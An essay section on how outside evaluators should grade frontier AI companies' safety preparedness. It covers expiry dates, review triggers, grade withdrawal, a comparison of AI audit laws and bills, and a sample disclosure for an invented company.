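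Credit downgrades were expensive to prepare and unwelcome. S&P acknowledged in its 2015 settlement that some of its executives had complained it was holding back downgrades for fear of losing business. A downgrade can also cause the trouble the agency is warning about. When the agencies cut the insurer AIG's rating in September 2008, its contracts let trading partners demand more than $10 billion in extra collateral, and the government rescued it the next day. An evaluator of AI companies may similarly hesitate to lower a grade if doing so could drive away the customers whose money pays for a company's safety staff.

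An evaluator who grades twice a year will usually be describing a company's previous models. The evidence behind the AI Safety Index's summer grades was about a month old on publication. With the same delay and grades published every six months, the evidence behind the current grade is between one and seven months old. If a company releases a model every three months, at dates unrelated to the grading, that evidence will predate its newest model 89 per cent of the time.

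Grading more often would help, but each full audit costs money and takes months. The evaluator can instead set aside part of the fee for monitoring between grades. For example, a third of a $1.2 million fee is $400,000, enough to pay a small team for six months. Those staff should be able to reopen a grade without asking the people who assigned it, who may be reluctant to admit it was wrong.

### Expiry dates, reviews and withdrawal

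Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings stay valid only while the assumptions behind them hold. Each finding would name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changed materially, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation company has to seek an amendment to its approval when changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements. There is no agreement yet on how large a change to an AI system must be to count as material.

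An expiry date covers gradual changes that nobody reports. Six months is a reasonable maximum for a frontier company, and the evaluator should count from the last day of evidence, because counting from publication would reward slow work. Some events should reopen the grade sooner:

| Event | What the evaluator does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases a more capable model or gives an existing one a powerful new tool | Repeats the most important tests | 30 days |
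| A monitoring alert goes unexplained for three days | Asks for the logs and interviews the staff on duty | 7 days |
| The company weakens a safety promise | Grades it against both the old and new versions | 14 days |
| The company cuts its safety staff by a fifth | Checks which tests and reviews have stopped | 30 days |
| The company withdraws access that the grade depended on | Suspends the grade | Immediately |

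As soon as an event happens, the evaluator should publicly mark the grade "under review". If the company delays the review past its deadline, the grade should fall by one full letter until the review is finished. The company then has a reason to cooperate, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether to punish it.

If too many events trigger a review, the grade will be under review too often to be useful. For example, if a company releases a model every 90 days and each release triggers a 30-day review, its grade will be under review a third of the time. The evaluator could give minor updates a one-week check and save the full review for models that score clearly higher on tests of dangerous abilities.

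The deadlines should run from the event. Under the July bill, a verifier has seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, counted from when the verifier reaches that conclusion. At OpenAI, more than three weeks passed between the monitoring alert of 27 June and the alert that led to a full investigation. A verifier who had waited for the company to work out what was wrong would still have met the deadline.

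Another gap in the bill is that it doesn't require anyone to publish the urgent reports that the verifier sends to the government and the company. The company must publish a redacted version of each regular report, which the verifier writes at least every six months. For months, the public could go on reading a favourable report that the verifier no longer stood by.

#### When to withdraw

A lower grade means that the company is less well prepared than the evaluator thought, while a withdrawal means that the evaluator can no longer support any grade. The evaluator should withdraw the grade if:

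- it expires before the evaluator has new evidence
- the company gave false evidence on a point that affected the result
- a suspension for lost access lasts more than 30 days
- the evaluator discovers a conflict of interest in its own team that could have changed the grade

A company that expects a bad grade may try to force a withdrawal by ending the contract. Withdrawals can also hide a rater's mistakes. S&P withdrew its rating of Surf, the first CPDO, about a month before Gordy and Willemann's imitation of it defaulted. A later count of defaults only among notes with a current rating would omit a case like this one.

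Whenever the evaluator withdraws a grade, it should therefore publish the reason, the last grade and any grade it was about to give. It should keep following the company for at least a year and include any serious failure when it checks its past grades.

### What the law asks of outside assessors

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier AI companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Legislators agree much less about who should check them.

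| Law, code or bill | Status, December 2026 | Outside assessment | Legal benefit of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, alongside a binding law | Independent evaluators test models, with exceptions | None for the test alone |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company describes how it uses outside assessors | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | None |
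| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | None for the company |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verifiers | May help it win approval to release a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The government is less likely to block the model |

The EU code covers the most capable general-purpose models. A company that signs it agrees to have qualified outsiders test each model for large-scale risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. Evaluators are scarce, so companies may use the second exception often. Signatories must also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines their case that a model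 is safe. They can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so the legal benefit comes from following the whole code.

California requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how much those third parties were involved before they released a model. Developers don't have to hire an auditor. New York amended its law to follow California's closely.

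The July version of the FRONTIER Act would go much further. Any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. The auditor couldn't have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depended on the result. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

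The bill defines "good enough" as safeguards that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This differs from a preparedness grade because a company with weak safeguards could pass if its model was valuable enough. The verifier would also have to estimate both the model's benefits and tiny probabilities of catastrophe that nobody can estimate well.

The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own audit rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives the California and New York laws as examples of this clause's targets. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had argued that an earlier federal draft was harmful overall because it would broadly override state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor its two rivals would override stronger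 state laws.

The rival bills give assessment more direct consequences. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

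No law now in force in California, New York or the EU gives a company legal protection just for passing an outside assessment. Connecticut's pilot comes closest, because its certificates would help a company in court. If the MONITOR Act passed, a favourable finding could help determine whether a company may sell its product, and verifiers would face the kind of pressure that banks put on credit rating agencies.

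### A model disclosure

A reader should be able to see on one page what a grade means and when to stop trusting it. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, and what the auditor left out. They note that financial auditing commonly treats a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees, so the evaluator should also publish the share of its fees that comes from each company it grades. They also cite evidence that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings.

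Here is a disclosure for an invented company, Calder AI, on the same four-point scale as the AI Safety Index:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | How well Calder can prevent, detect and limit the misuse, theft and loss of control of its models. This is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. |
| Grade | C+ (2.30 out of 4) |
| Range | C- to B-, depending mainly on how easily an employee could copy the newest model |
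| Danger of the models | Higher than at the last grade. The newest model can attack a simulated company network without human help. |
| Weakest area | C-, for keeping control of more capable models |
| Access | Level 2, over five months. The evaluator tested two models without safeguards, read all 23 release decisions and chose 31 staff to interview. Calder refused to provide the logs of one internal model. |
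| Payer | Calder chose the evaluator and pays a fixed $1.2 million, a third of it for monitoring after publication. This is 7 per cent of the evaluator's yearly income. Calder also provided free model access worth $90,000. |
| Other evaluators consulted | One, which gave no provisional grade |
| Overrides | The rubric gave 2.42. One upward change added 0.05, and two downward changes took off 0.17. The log gives the reasons. |
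| Dissent | One of six graders gave a D, because Calder has never tested its shutdown procedure outside working hours |
| Forecast | 60 per cent chance that Calder cuts off a stolen account within an hour in the next unannounced drill |
| Expiry | 1 September 2027, six months after the last evidence. A more capable model, an unexplained alert, a weakened promise or a large cut in safety staff puts the grade under review sooner. Loss of access suspends it. |
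| Signed | The lead evaluator, by name |
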